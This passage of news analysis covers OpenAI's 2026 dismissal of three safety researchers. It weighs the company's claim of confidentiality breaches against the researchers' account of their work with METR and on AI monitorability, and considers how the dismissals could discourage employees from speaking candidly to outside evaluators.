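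OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not specify what the researchers had done.

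The researchers give a different account. Korbak says the company dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, and gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The letter also urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

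Both accounts may be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule for the sake of safety, and a company can enforce a reasonable rule more harshly against people it finds inconvenient. To judge, outsiders would need to know what the researchers shared and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by staff who did not work on safety. Neither side has published this information.

The effect on colleagues does not depend on who is right. The three researchers feared that the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company. An outside evaluator depends on employees who will explain how a system works and where its problems are. If those employees know that three colleagues lost their jobs but not what the offence was, their safest course is to tell the evaluator as little as possible.
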